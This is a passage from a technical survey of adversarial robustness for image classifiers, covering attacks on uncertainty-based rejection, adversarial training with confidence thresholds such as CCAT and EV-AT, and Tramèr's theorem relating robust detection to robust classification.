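*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes a more general attack. The averages in a Bayesian prediction usually have no exact formula, but an attacker can estimate them by sampling. One version of the attack moves a chosen quantity, such as the entropy, towards a target value. At each step it uses one set of samples to estimate how far the quantity is from the target and an independent set to estimate its gradient. In another version, the attacker chooses a complete predictive distribution, such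 as 95% cat and 5% frog, and alters the image until the model's prediction is close to it. This controls both the class and the uncertainty, much as copying a clean image's logits does. Arce and colleagues report that their attacks on uncertainty were notably effective.

### Evidential outputs

Evidential networks are designed to get a similar separation from a single run. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) replaces the softmax output with the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities. The network outputs a positive number αₖ for each class. The sum of these numbers, α₀, is the precision, and the expected probability of class k is αₖ/α₀. With three classes, outputs of (18, 1, 1) and (180, 10, 10) both give the first class 90%, but α₀ is 20 for the first output and 200 for the second. A larger sum represents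 more evidence, so the system can reject inputs with a small sum.

The 2018 paper reports clearly better robustness to attack than earlier methods on two datasets. But α₀, like softmax confidence, is a function of the pixels, and an attacker can follow its gradient. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) used this attack to test how well several Dirichlet-based networks could tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. PostNet's detection score for separating CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers fell from 82.4% to 22.3% when the attacker altered the photographs with a radius of 0.5, and to 21.8% when the attacker altered the house numbers instead. PriorNet was much more robust on handwritten characters, where its score fell only from 99.6% to 98.0% at that radius, but it fell to 76.0% at a radius of 2. These tests measured how well the networks detected unfamiliar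 images, so they don't show how many confident misclassifications the networks would have accepted.

### Why the same approach keeps working

Any score s(x) that a system uses for rejection is computable from the image. If its gradient is usable, an attacker can add the score to the loss:

minimise L(x′) + λ · max( s(x′) − τₛ, 0 ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

L is low when the network gives the wrong class, τₛ is the highest uncertainty the system accepts, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is zero once the system would accept the image. The attacks on the density detector and the retrained logit detector both have this form. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) calls any attack that lowers a model's uncertainty in this way an "over-confidence attack".

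If the score is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws. If some step has no useful gradient, the attacker can run the real system forwards and substitute a similar smooth function for that step when calculating the gradient backwards. Estimating the gradient from nearby images also works. Tramèr and colleagues did this to a network that was meant to classify attacked images rather than reject them, and that was designed to have a jagged, misleading gradient. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%.

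Adding the detector's score directly to the attack's objective isn't always the best way to use it, as the dropout attack showed. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence that rejects images whose class probabilities are unusual for their class, minimising the detector's score was slow and unsuccessful. They did better by matching the features (the values at an inner layer of the network) of a clean image from another class. Everything the defence computes from those features then looks normal, and on CIFAR-10 this attack succeeded every time.

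This argument explains why a defender can't count on an attacker ignoring the score, but it doesn't prove that a suitable image always exists within the perturbation budget. The attacker has to satisfy two conditions with one small change, which is sometimes hard, as it was for density on MNIST. Nearly all of these attacks also targeted networks with ordinary training. The 2024 paper on uncertainty attacks notes that robust models with principled estimates of epistemic uncertainty are hard to find, because researchers who work on adversarial training have shown little interest in Bayesian methods.

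### What randomness and ensembles still buy

Randomness makes knowing the exact network much less useful to an attacker. The attacker can't predict which units dropout will switch off, so the altered image has to work on nearly every version of the network that dropout could produce. Carlini and Wagner point out that this is about as hard as making an image that transfers to a network the attacker has never seen, which on CIFAR-10 takes roughly four times as large a change. They considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, and they thought randomness was the most promising direction for further work. If someone found a way to stop adversarial examples from transferring, a random defence might detect them.

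Running a model thirty times per image takes thirty times as much computation as running it once, and the ten-noise version of the test by Roth and colleagues needs thousands of runs. Randomness can also help an attacker who is allowed to try repeatedly. Tramèr and colleagues found that one randomised digit classifier misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, an attacker who submits the same unaltered image 20 times has a 64% chance of causing at least one mistake.

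An ensemble, which combines several separately trained networks, also forces the attacker to fool many networks at once. The attacker can again add up their losses, as in the dropout attack, which in effect targeted an ensemble of K networks. Tramèr and colleagues examined an ensemble whose members were trained to differ in how they ranked the wrong classes. Its reported accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10, with a budget of only 0.01, was measured using attacks with as few as ten steps, and stronger attacks reduced it substantially. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether an ensemble would do better if it rejected every input on which its members didn't all agree. The dropout results suggest that this rule would force attackers to make larger changes but wouldn't rule attacks out.

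Bayesian averaging remains useful when nobody is attacking. When Feng and colleagues mixed clean images with randomly noisy ones instead of adversarial ones, each of their networks averaged at least 97.9% accuracy on the images it accepted.

The type of network the detector is used with may matter more than the choice of score. Tramèr and colleagues note that on adversarially trained networks it is hard to alter an image so that its logits match those of another class. The logit-copying attack would therefore probably fail on these networks. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether the noise test works on them or whether some other attack would beat it.

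## Can training make confidence dependable under attack?

Most of the attacks described so far targeted networks trained only on clean images. Ordinary training does not discourage confident mistakes on altered images, so rejection may work better if the network also trains on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. Wu and colleagues argued that adversarial training has this benefit and proved part of their claim.

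### Why adversarial training should help

Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues proposed it, looks for network weights that minimise the average worst-case loss:

R = average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

PGD searches for the worst δ during training, and L is usually the cross-entropy, −log p_y. Suppose that somewhere within the budget the network gives a wrong class a probability of at least p. The right class then has at most 1 − p, so the worst-case loss for that image is at least −log(1 − p). If many images had such a point nearby, the average loss would be high. Markov's inequality turns this into a bound:

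share of images with a wrong answer of confidence p or more within the budget ≤ R / (−log(1 − p))

If R is 0.5, the bound is 72% for wrong answers with at least 50% confidence, 22% for those with at least 90%, and 11% for those with at least 99%. Confident mistakes therefore have to be rarer, but low-confidence mistakes, which a threshold can reject, may remain common.

The bound is limited as a guarantee because it uses the true maximum loss over all allowed changes, averaged over new images, whereas training only measures the loss that PGD finds on the training images. It also doesn't cover the confidence of correct answers. A network that gave every class 10% would never make a confident mistake, but any useful threshold would also reject its correct answers.

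### What happened when Wu and colleagues tried it

Wu and colleagues tested two versions of a CIFAR-10 network, one that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially and one trained normally. For each of 1,000 test images that the network classified correctly, they ran PGD towards every wrong class and kept the most confident mistake. The table shows how many images they could still get misclassified when the system rejected answers below a confidence threshold.

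| Training | L∞ budget | Fooled, no threshold | Fooled, 90% threshold | Fooled, 99% threshold | Correct clean answers kept (90% / 99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 86.7% / 72.6% |
| Adversarial | 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 3.8% | 90.0% / 75.4% |
| Adversarial | 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 16.0% | 90.0% / 76.5% |
| Normal | 0.010 | 99.3% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 97.2% / 92.6% |

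On the normally trained network, a 99% threshold stopped almost no successful attacks, even at the smallest budget. On the adversarially trained network, a 90% threshold stopped four-fifths of the successful attacks at a budget of 0.010, but only about a seventh at 0.030, which is close to the budget used in training. That threshold also rejected at least a tenth of the correct answers on clean images, far more than the 1% that Stutz and colleagues consider acceptable.

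The last column also shows that adversarial training makes a network less confident when it is right. The threshold therefore has to separate mistakes from correct answers when both have moderate confidence, which is harder than the fall in confident mistakes might suggest.

The figures at 0.030 are probably too favourable. Croce and Hein later used the full AutoAttack suite to reduce the accuracy of what is probably the same network from 87.1% to 44.0% at almost the same budget. The attacks fooled it on about 49% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 34.7% in the table. In a separate test on 300 random images, Wu and colleagues used a modified Carlini and Wagner attack and found mistakes with at least 90% confidence on 26 of them (9%), compared with 277 for the normally trained network. PGD found such mistakes on 29.7% of images at the same budget.

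Wu and colleagues also tried to correct attacked images instead of rejecting them. Their system returns the most confident answer it finds in a small region around each input. At a budget of 0.010, attacks towards each wrong class changed the network's answer in 352 of 9,000 cases. The search restored the right class in 94 of these, but introduced a mistake in 27 cases where the attack had failed. The attacks targeted only the network, so an attacker who accounted for the search might do better.

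### How much the threshold adds

A system that combines adversarial training with rejection gets some of its robustness from each. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* compares the same networks with and without a rejection threshold. The table gives robust accuracy with detection for standard adversarial training and for TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between the network's predictions on a clean image and on its attacked version. The attacks included AutoAttack and a search for the most confident mistake. The thresholds were set to reject 1% of correct clean answers on MNIST and 5% on the other two datasets.

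| Test set | L∞ budget | Standard, no threshold | Standard, with threshold | TRADES, no threshold | TRADES, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 84.7% | 91.6% | 89.3% | 94.0% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 45.1% | 46.1% | 52.0% | 52.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 47.6% | 50.0% | 48.7% | 50.0% |

A normally trained network would score close to zero in every column, so on CIFAR-10 adversarial training accounts for nearly 48 percentage points and the threshold adds 2.4. Gaining those 2.4 points meant rejecting 13% of clean test images, though the network would have misclassified many of them. Accuracy on the clean images it accepted rose from 84.8% to 90.6%. The threshold helped much more on MNIST, where it removed almost half of the remaining failures.

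With twice the budget, 16/255, the threshold lowered the CIFAR-10 score from 10.8% to 10.5%. This can happen because rejecting a clean image counts as a failure, and at that budget the threshold stopped too few attacks to offset those failures.

### Training for low confidence

Wu and colleagues suspected that a budget of 0.03 was too large a region in which to demand confident, correct answers. They suggested training for high confidence close to each image and low confidence further away. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, or CCAT, which Stutz and colleagues introduced later, applies a similar idea within the budget itself. Each training step works as follows:

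1. Split a batch of training images in half and leave one half unaltered.
2. For each image in the other half, search within the budget for the change δ that gives some wrong class the highest probability.
3. Calculate how much of the original label to keep: λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ.
4. Set the target for the altered image to λ times the true label, plus (1 − λ) times an equal probability for every class.
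5. Adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to these targets on the altered half and to the true labels on the clean half.

The exponent ρ controls how quickly λ, the weight on the true label, falls as the perturbation grows. Stutz and colleagues used 10. If the altered picture of a frog differs from the original by a tenth of the budget, λ is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. The target is then 41% for frog and 6.5% for each of the other nine classes. At half the budget, λ is only 0.001 and the target is almost 10% for every class. At the full budget, it is exactly 10%.

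Standard adversarial training teaches the network to predict the true label with full confidence everywhere within the budget, but doesn't specify what it should predict beyond that. Stutz and colleagues argue that a network can sensibly keep predicting equal probabilities as the changes grow, but not high confidence in one class, because large enough changes eventually lead to images of other classes. They therefore expected a CCAT network to keep its confidence low for larger changes and for kinds of attack that weren't used in training.

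The fading label also helps with clean images. Suppose there are only two possible inputs, exactly ε apart, with different labels. An attacker can turn either into the other, so standard adversarial training trains the network towards both labels at both points. The network can then do no better than give both inputs the more common label, so it gets the rarer one wrong. CCAT's target for an input altered by the full ε is equal probabilities, so only the clean half of the batch favours one label over the other, and the network can get both inputs right. On CIFAR-10, CCAT's error on clean images before rejection was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for standard adversarial training and 8.3% for ordinary training.

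### Results on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

The models in the next table were trained using either method on half clean and half attacked images, with an L∞ budget of 0.03. The figures are thresholded robust errors (lower is better), with the threshold set to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images.

| Attack | SVHN, standard | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
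|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.03 (seen in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| L∞, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| L2, 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| L1, 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| L0, 10 pixels | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Any change to a 3-pixel border | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |

Against the familiar attack, CCAT did better than standard adversarial training on SVHN and worse on CIFAR-10. It did much better against most unfamiliar attacks, which standard adversarial training hardly resisted. CCAT also seemed to fix the overconfidence on random noise that Hein and colleagues had described. When Stutz and colleagues started from noise and raised the confidence as far as the L∞ budget allowed, the standard CIFAR-10 network accepted 75% of the resulting images and the CCAT network accepted none.

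The L2 figures for CCAT can't be the true worst case, however. If no pixel value changes by more than 0.03, the L2 size of the change is at most 0.03 × √3,072, or 1.66. An L2 budget of 2 therefore includes every change that the L∞ budget of 0.03 allows, so a perfect attacker using it would fool the system on at least as many images, but the L2 attacks fooled it on fewer. Allowing for the effect of rejected images on the calculation, the true L2 error is at least about 38% on SVHN and 61% on CIFAR-10, instead of 29.0% and 52.2%. Those minimums are still well below the 98% to 99% for standard adversarial training, but they come only from the L∞ attacks, and the true errors could be much higher.

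On SVHN, the best single attack run against standard adversarial training produced an error of 52.1%, and combining all 84 runs raised it only to 56.0%. Against CCAT, the best run produced 23.6% and the combination 39.1%. Stutz and colleagues read this larger gap as a sign that CCAT is harder to break. It also means that each run against CCAT missed many of the mistakes that others found, so a better attack would probably find more.

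### Stronger attacks on CCAT

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* reports such an attack, a form of the maximum-confidence attack that maximises the logarithm of each wrong class's probability instead of the probability itself and uses several step sizes. The next table compares it with the attack that Stutz and colleagues designed for CCAT. The figures are robust accuracy with detection, so higher is better. The last column is for standard adversarial training with a confidence threshold.

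| Test set | L∞ budget | CCAT, original attack | CCAT, stronger attack | Standard with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 88.5% | 83.2% | 91.6% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 85.3% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 64.1% | 45.3% | 46.1% |
| SVHN | 16/255 | 62.3% | 9.1% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.7% | 27.7% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 38.2% | 8.8% | 10.5% |

CCAT's advantage on SVHN disappeared, and on CIFAR-10 it did much worse than standard adversarial training against changes up to the maximum size used in training. Its resistance to larger L∞ changes remained only on MNIST. The resistance there was dramatic, but CCAT's score comes partly from rejecting inputs with very small changes that it could have classified correctly.

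The table covers only L∞ attacks. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* includes an L2 test with a smaller budget of about 0.5. CCAT correctly classified 67.1% of the images it accepted, compared with 69.1% for standard adversarial training with a threshold, so CCAT had no advantage in this test. This result doesn't show how the two compare at the L2 budget of 2, where standard adversarial training had failed almost completely.

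Results in the same paper confirm that the choice of attack matters far more for CCAT than for other methods. Within the L∞ budget of 8/255, switching from a 100-step PGD attack to one that targets each wrong class lowered accuracy on accepted images from 51.7% to 34.2% for CCAT and from 57.6% to 53.7% for TRADES.

### Estimating the true class's probability

CCAT changes the confidence itself, while another approach keeps it and trains a second output to correct it. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics* starts from an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that classified 53.6% of images correctly under a 10-step PGD attack. A confidence threshold that rejected at most 5% of correct answers raised accuracy to 57.2% on the accepted images. If the 5% limit applied to the attacked images, the threshold rejected only about 18% of the mistakes.

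The rule described earlier, which rejects by the probability of the true class and so requires knowing the right answer, would have given 88.8%. When the model's confidence in its answer is above 50%, the true class has a probability above 50% if the answer is right and below 50% if it is wrong, so a threshold of 50% perfectly separates these right answers from the wrong ones.

This makes 88.8% a poor guide to what a real system could achieve. Anyone who can tell whether the true class's probability is above or below 50% already knows whether the answer is right. The comparison doesn't show that the network contains that information in a form a detector could use.

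The proposed system tries to estimate the true class's probability with a small extra network, which receives the same internal features as the classifier and outputs a number A between 0 and 1. The rejection score is called rectified confidence:

rectified confidence = A(x) · max pᵢ(x)

Training pushes this product towards the true class's probability. When the classifier is right, the ideal A is 1. If an altered frog image gets 60% for cat and 30% for frog, the ideal A is 0.5, which gives a rectified confidence of 30%.

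The paper proves that A can separate correct answers from wrong ones even when it is imperfect. Suppose A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value, where ξ is below 1, and the system accepts only answers whose confidence c is above 1/(2 − ξ). For a correct answer, A is at least 1 − ξ/2, so the rectified confidence is at least c(1 − ξ/2), which is more than 1/2. For a wrong answer, the true class has a probability of at most 1 − c, so the rectified confidence is at most 1 − c + cξ/2, which is less than 1/2. If ξ = 0.5, A may be off by up to 0.25, and the confidence must exceed 2/3.

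Nobody can check ξ for a new image, because the ideal A depends on the true class. An attacker can also look for an image on which A is badly wrong, and the theorem doesn't limit how many such images there are. Learning an A that stays accurate under every allowed change is a task the paper itself compares to training a classifier with certified robustness, and rejection was supposed to avoid that kind of problem.

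The gains were small even against PGD attacks that ignored the new score. For a network with standard adversarial training, accuracy on accepted images rose from 57.3% with ordinary confidence to 58.2% with rectified confidence. For a network trained with TRADES, it rose from 57.6% to 58.5%.

The paper also reports that the method outperformed its baselines against five adaptive objectives, most of which aimed for both a wrong answer and a high rectified confidence. In another test, the average L2 change needed to fool the classifier was 0.87, rising to 3.28 when the attack also had to fool the rejection score. That test was unusually strict, however, because the attacked image had to score above the median training image, a threshold that would reject about half of a system's ordinary inputs.

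*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* used adaptive attacks that maximised the product of A and a wrong class's probability, and the gain disappeared. Robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 was 48.8% with rectified confidence and 50.0% with ordinary confidence on a standard adversarially trained network. The figures were 44.8% and 46.1% on SVHN, and 91.2% and 91.6% on MNIST.

### Evidential adversarial training

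The most recent attempt is *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026), which points out that adversarial training aims for correct answers under attack but doesn't check whether the remaining mistakes are the most uncertain answers. The paper compared six existing training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the same networks and the same four ways of varying the training images. It found that methods with better accuracy under attack were often worse at ranking their mistakes as the most uncertain answers.

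Their own method, EV-AT, has the network output a positive number αₖ for each class, as in the evidential networks described earlier. One part of the training loss rewards the right answer on clean images and penalises evidence for wrong classes. The other part uses PGD to find the allowed change to the image that shifts the log αₖ values most, and training reduces that shift. If no log αₖ can move by more than 0.1, no class's expected probability can change by more than a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22.

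EV-AT's rejection score is the entropy of the expected probabilities, which are each αₖ divided by the sum of all the α values. Outputs of (18, 1, 1) and (180, 10, 10) therefore get the same score, even though the second contains ten times as much evidence. Sournac and colleagues note that these expected probabilities are the softmax of the log αₖ values. EV-AT therefore rejects inputs using the same kind of softmax probability as an ordinary network, so any improvement has to come from training.

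Their main measure is the AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. For each possible threshold, it takes the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong, and it averages this as the share of accepted inputs goes from none to all. A lower value is better. It depends on the error rate e and on how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones:

AUGRC = e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC)

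A method can therefore lower its AUGRC simply by making fewer mistakes. Solving for the AUROC separates the two effects. The last column below gives the calculated AUROC for CIFAR-10 networks trained with basic variation of the images. IKL-AT is related to TRADES but uses a modified penalty. TRADES-AWP adds adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training.

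| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | AUGRC under AutoAttack | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 85.1% | 51.6% | 12.3% | 98% |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 11.3% | 94% |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 11.3% | 93% |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 10.7% | 97% |

EV-AT is the most accurate on clean images, and its accuracy under attack is close to that of the two newer methods. It ranks its mistakes about as well as standard adversarial training does, so its advantage over standard adversarial training comes from making fewer mistakes.

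Part of EV-AT's advantage also comes from its use of weight perturbation. Sournac and colleagues tested this with a different way of varying the training images. Removing weight perturbation raised EV-AT's AUGRC, averaged over the clean and attacked results, from 6.7% to 8.2%, slightly worse than the 7.9% for standard adversarial training.

The implied AUROCs under attack are suspiciously high. The same calculation on clean images gives about 87% for standard adversarial training and 86% for EV-AT, and an attack shouldn't make mistakes easier to recognise. The cause is probably AutoAttack, which, as *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics* notes, returns an altered image when it succeeds and the original image when it fails. The right answers in the test are therefore for clean images, while the wrong ones come from an attack designed to cause any mistake, confident or not. In that paper's own tests,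 a threshold raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.6% to 84.3% among accepted images, compared with 58.2% under PGD.

As a further check, Sournac and colleagues tested both methods against PGD, and EV-AT still outperformed IKL-AT. But ordinary PGD also searches for wrong answers without optimizing for confident ones. These results are good evidence that EV-AT makes a network more accurate under attack, but much weaker evidence that its uncertainty would expose an attack designed to keep that uncertainty low.

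## Is rejecting an adversarial example easier than classifying it?

Tramèr proved in 2022 that rejecting adversarial examples can be only somewhat easier than classifying them. To reject an altered picture of a frog, a system only has to detect that something is wrong with it, while a classifier has to identify the frog. But if a detector (here, a classifier that can also output ⊥) withstands changes up to a distance ε, anyone who has it can build a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2 equally well, without any more training data. That classifier would be far too slow to run. Still, any claim that a detector is robust up to ε implies that an equally robust classifier exists for ε/2, and researchers know much more about how robust classifiers can be.

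### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a detector has a robust accuracy with detection of 60% at distance ε, meaning that on 60% of images it gets the clean version right and accepts no wrong class within ε. The following classifier then has an ordinary robust accuracy of at least 60% at ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input x̂. If it gives a class, output that class.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output the class it gives there.
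3. If it accepts none of them, output a random class.

Suppose images lie along a line, with a clean frog at 0 and distance measured in steps of 1/255. The detector answers "frog" up to 2, rejects images from there to 8, and answers "cat" from 9 onwards, so it withstands changes of up to 8 steps. If an attacker who can move 4 steps submits the image at 4, the detector rejects it, and the classifier then searches every image within 4 steps, from 0 to 8. The detector accepts some of these images, including the clean frog, and labels all the ones it accepts "frog", so the search must end with "frog". If the attacker could move 6 steps, the search would run from 2 to 10 and might find a "cat" first, which is why the classifier is guaranteed to withstand only half the distance that the detector does.

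The general proof uses the triangle inequality, by which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. If x is the clean image and x′ is any image that the search finds, then

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

If the detector is robust on x, it never accepts an image within ε of x and gives it the wrong class, so its class for x′ is correct. The search always finds an accepted image, because the detector accepts x itself, which is within ε/2 of x̂. The new classifier can therefore fail on an image under perturbations of size up to ε/2 only if the detector fails on the same image under perturbations of size up to ε. Accuracy on clean images doesn't fall, because the classifier returns the detector's answer whenever the detector accepts.

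Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If one or two digits flip, the receiver gets something like 011, which matches neither message, and knows there was an error. The receiver can correct the error by picking the nearer message, here 111, but this is only reliable if at most one digit flipped. The code can therefore detect up to two errors but correct only one. Clean images correspond to the valid messages, and an attack corresponds to the flipped digits.

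### From a classifier to a detector

Tramèr also proves the converse. Starting from a classifier that withstands changes of ε/2, one can build a detector that withstands changes of ε. It accepts an input only if the classifier gives the same class to every input within ε/2 of it. Suppose this detector accepts an altered frog, at distance ε from the original, as a cat. The classifier must then answer "cat" everywhere within ε/2 of the altered image, including at the point halfway back to the original. But that point is within ε/2 of the clean frog, so the classifier was not robust on this image to begin with. (Halfway points exist for the L2 and L∞ norms but not for every measure of distance. If an attacker has changed three pixels, nobody can undo one and a half of them.)

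This detector loses accuracy on clean images. It rejects every clean image that has a differently classified image within ε/2, even if the classifier labels the clean image correctly. Its clean accuracy therefore equals the classifier's robust accuracy. The top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, classifies 93.68% of images correctly without an attack and 73.71% under attack at an L∞ budget of 8/255. If 73.71% were the exact robust accuracy, the resulting detector would have 73.71% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255, but 20% of all clean images would be correctly classified and still rejected.

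A confidence threshold on the same network would not have this guarantee at 16/255. The slow detector checks whether the classifier assigns a different class to any nearby image, while a threshold depends only on the probabilities for the image it receives.

### Checking a published claim

The theorem lets a reader judge a detector by the standards for classifiers. Tramèr compares two fictitious defences for CIFAR-10, a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 and a detector with 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. An expert in 2022 would have doubted the first claim immediately, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. The second claim implies the first, even though it sounds more modest.

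Papers on detectors often report separate error rates, which have to be combined before this comparison is possible. A system can fail on an image in three ways: the network misclassifies the clean version, the detector rejects the clean version (a false positive), or the detector accepts an altered version that the network misclassifies (a false negative). The chance that at least one of these happens is no greater than the sum of their chances:

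failure rate ≤ clean error + false positive rate + false negative rate

For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 detector with a clean error of 5%, a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of at most 19% at an L2 budget of 4. These add up to 44%, so the implied robust accuracy with detection is at least 56%, and may be higher because the sum counts some images twice. By the theorem, a classifier could then reach 56% at an L2 budget of 2, while the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that budget. The false negative rate was measured with one attack, and a stronger attack would probably have raised it.

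The same group reported a false negative rate of at most 5% on MNIST with an L2 budget of 8.9. That budget is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which a detector has no basis for rejecting.

Miller and colleagues claimed 75% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector at an L2 budget of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Tramèr made the same comparison for 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier better than any known at the time. The next table shows seven of the 14, all for CIFAR-10 except the one by Hendrycks and Gimpel, which is for ImageNet.

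| Detector | Claim with detection | Implied classifier | Best classifier in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Liu | 96% at L∞ 4/255 | 96% at 2/255 | 85% |
| Lee and colleagues | 81% at L∞ 20/255 | 81% at 10/255 | 59% |
| Li and colleagues | 80% at L∞ 26/255 | 80% at 13/255 | 44% |
| Miller and colleagues | 75% at L2 2.9 | 75% at 1.45 | 30% |
| Feinman and colleagues | 43% at L2 2.7 | 43% at 1.35 | 36% |
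| Roth and colleagues | 66% at L∞ 8/255 | 66% at 4/255 | 79% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | 76% at L∞ 10/255 | 76% at 5/255 | 30% |

Tramèr attributes most of the excess to papers that tested only fixed attacks and treated the result as robustness to all attacks. Some of the 12 are narrow cases, including Feinman and colleagues' detector and an ImageNet detector that exceeded the best classifier by only 2 percentage points. Roth and colleagues' detector passed the check, even though an adaptive attack had already beaten it completely. The check can therefore show that a claim is implausible, but passing it is no evidence that the claim is true.

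### Would the claims look better in 2026?

Robust classifiers have improved since 2022, so the same claims could be less implausible today. The next table gives the best current results on RobustBench. All rows except the first come from the survey in Bunzel (2026), *VanillaBench*.

| Test set and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
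| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The last three figures may be slightly too high because they come from networks that use a method called MeanSparse. This method appeared to set the CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 with 75.28%, until a stronger attack reduced that to 73.10%.

Robust accuracy can only fall as the budget grows, so several of the old claims are still out of reach. Li and colleagues' detector implies 80% robust accuracy at 13/255 and Lee and colleagues' implies 81% at 10/255, both above today's 73.7% at the smaller budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector implies 76% at 5/255, compared with today's 62.1% at 4/255. Ma and Liu's implies 96% at 2/255, but none of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's L∞ list has a clean accuracy above 95.2%. Miller and colleagues' claim is harder to judge because its implied L2 budget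 of 1.45 is about three times the leaderboard's 0.5.

The record has also not improved since 2024. The network with 73.7% comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that larger networks and more data would raise robust accuracy slowly to a plateau near 90%. From a small test, they estimated a similar limit for humans, because some attacked images no longer match their original class. A claim of 95% for a detector at 16/255 would therefore imply a classifier more accurate than people at 8/255.

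### Certified detectors

The figures so far come from attacks, which can miss adversarial examples. A certified defence instead proves, for a given image, that no allowed change can cause a misclassification that the defence fails to reject. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr compared a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues.

| Detector's L∞ budget | Certified accuracy with detection | Certified accuracy of the classifier at half that budget |
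|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The pairs nearly match, as expected if classification is about twice as hard as detection in terms of distance. The evidence is only suggestive, because it compares two particular methods and the theorem doesn't require the best practical systems to match. Tramèr adds that a slow classifier with a better certified score would not be very surprising, since exhaustive search can certify any classifier that really is robust.

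The table also shows that the doubled distance may add little accuracy at a fixed budget. At 8/255, the certified detector scores 37% and the certified classifier 33%. The gain is small because halving the budget doesn't raise the classifier's accuracy much.

A certified classifier can also serve as a detector that is fast enough to use. The system tries to certify each input at 4/255 and rejects the input if it can't. By the halfway argument, Zhang and colleagues' classifier would then have at least 39% certified accuracy with detection at 8/255. But it would classify only 39% of clean images correctly, because it rejects every image it can't certify.

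### How far the theorem reaches

The classifier is slow because it has to search for an accepted input. With a budget of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, so there are up to 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images to check. A gradient search might find an accepted image quickly, but the proof holds only if the search succeeds whenever such an image exists.

A robust detector implies only a slow robust classifier, which would be unsurprising if slow robust classifiers were much easier to build than fast ones. Tramèr argues against this possibility on the grounds that current methods seem to lack data more than computing power. Adversarially trained models can classify every CIFAR-10 training image correctly under attack, so they have enough capacity, but they do much worse on new images. Schmidt and colleagues proved for an artificial task that robust classification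 needs more data than ordinary classification, however much computation is available. The classifier built from a detector also uses its extra computation only after training, which presumably helps less than unlimited computation during training would. The argument is persuasive but not a proof, and Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether slow methods could do better on natural images.

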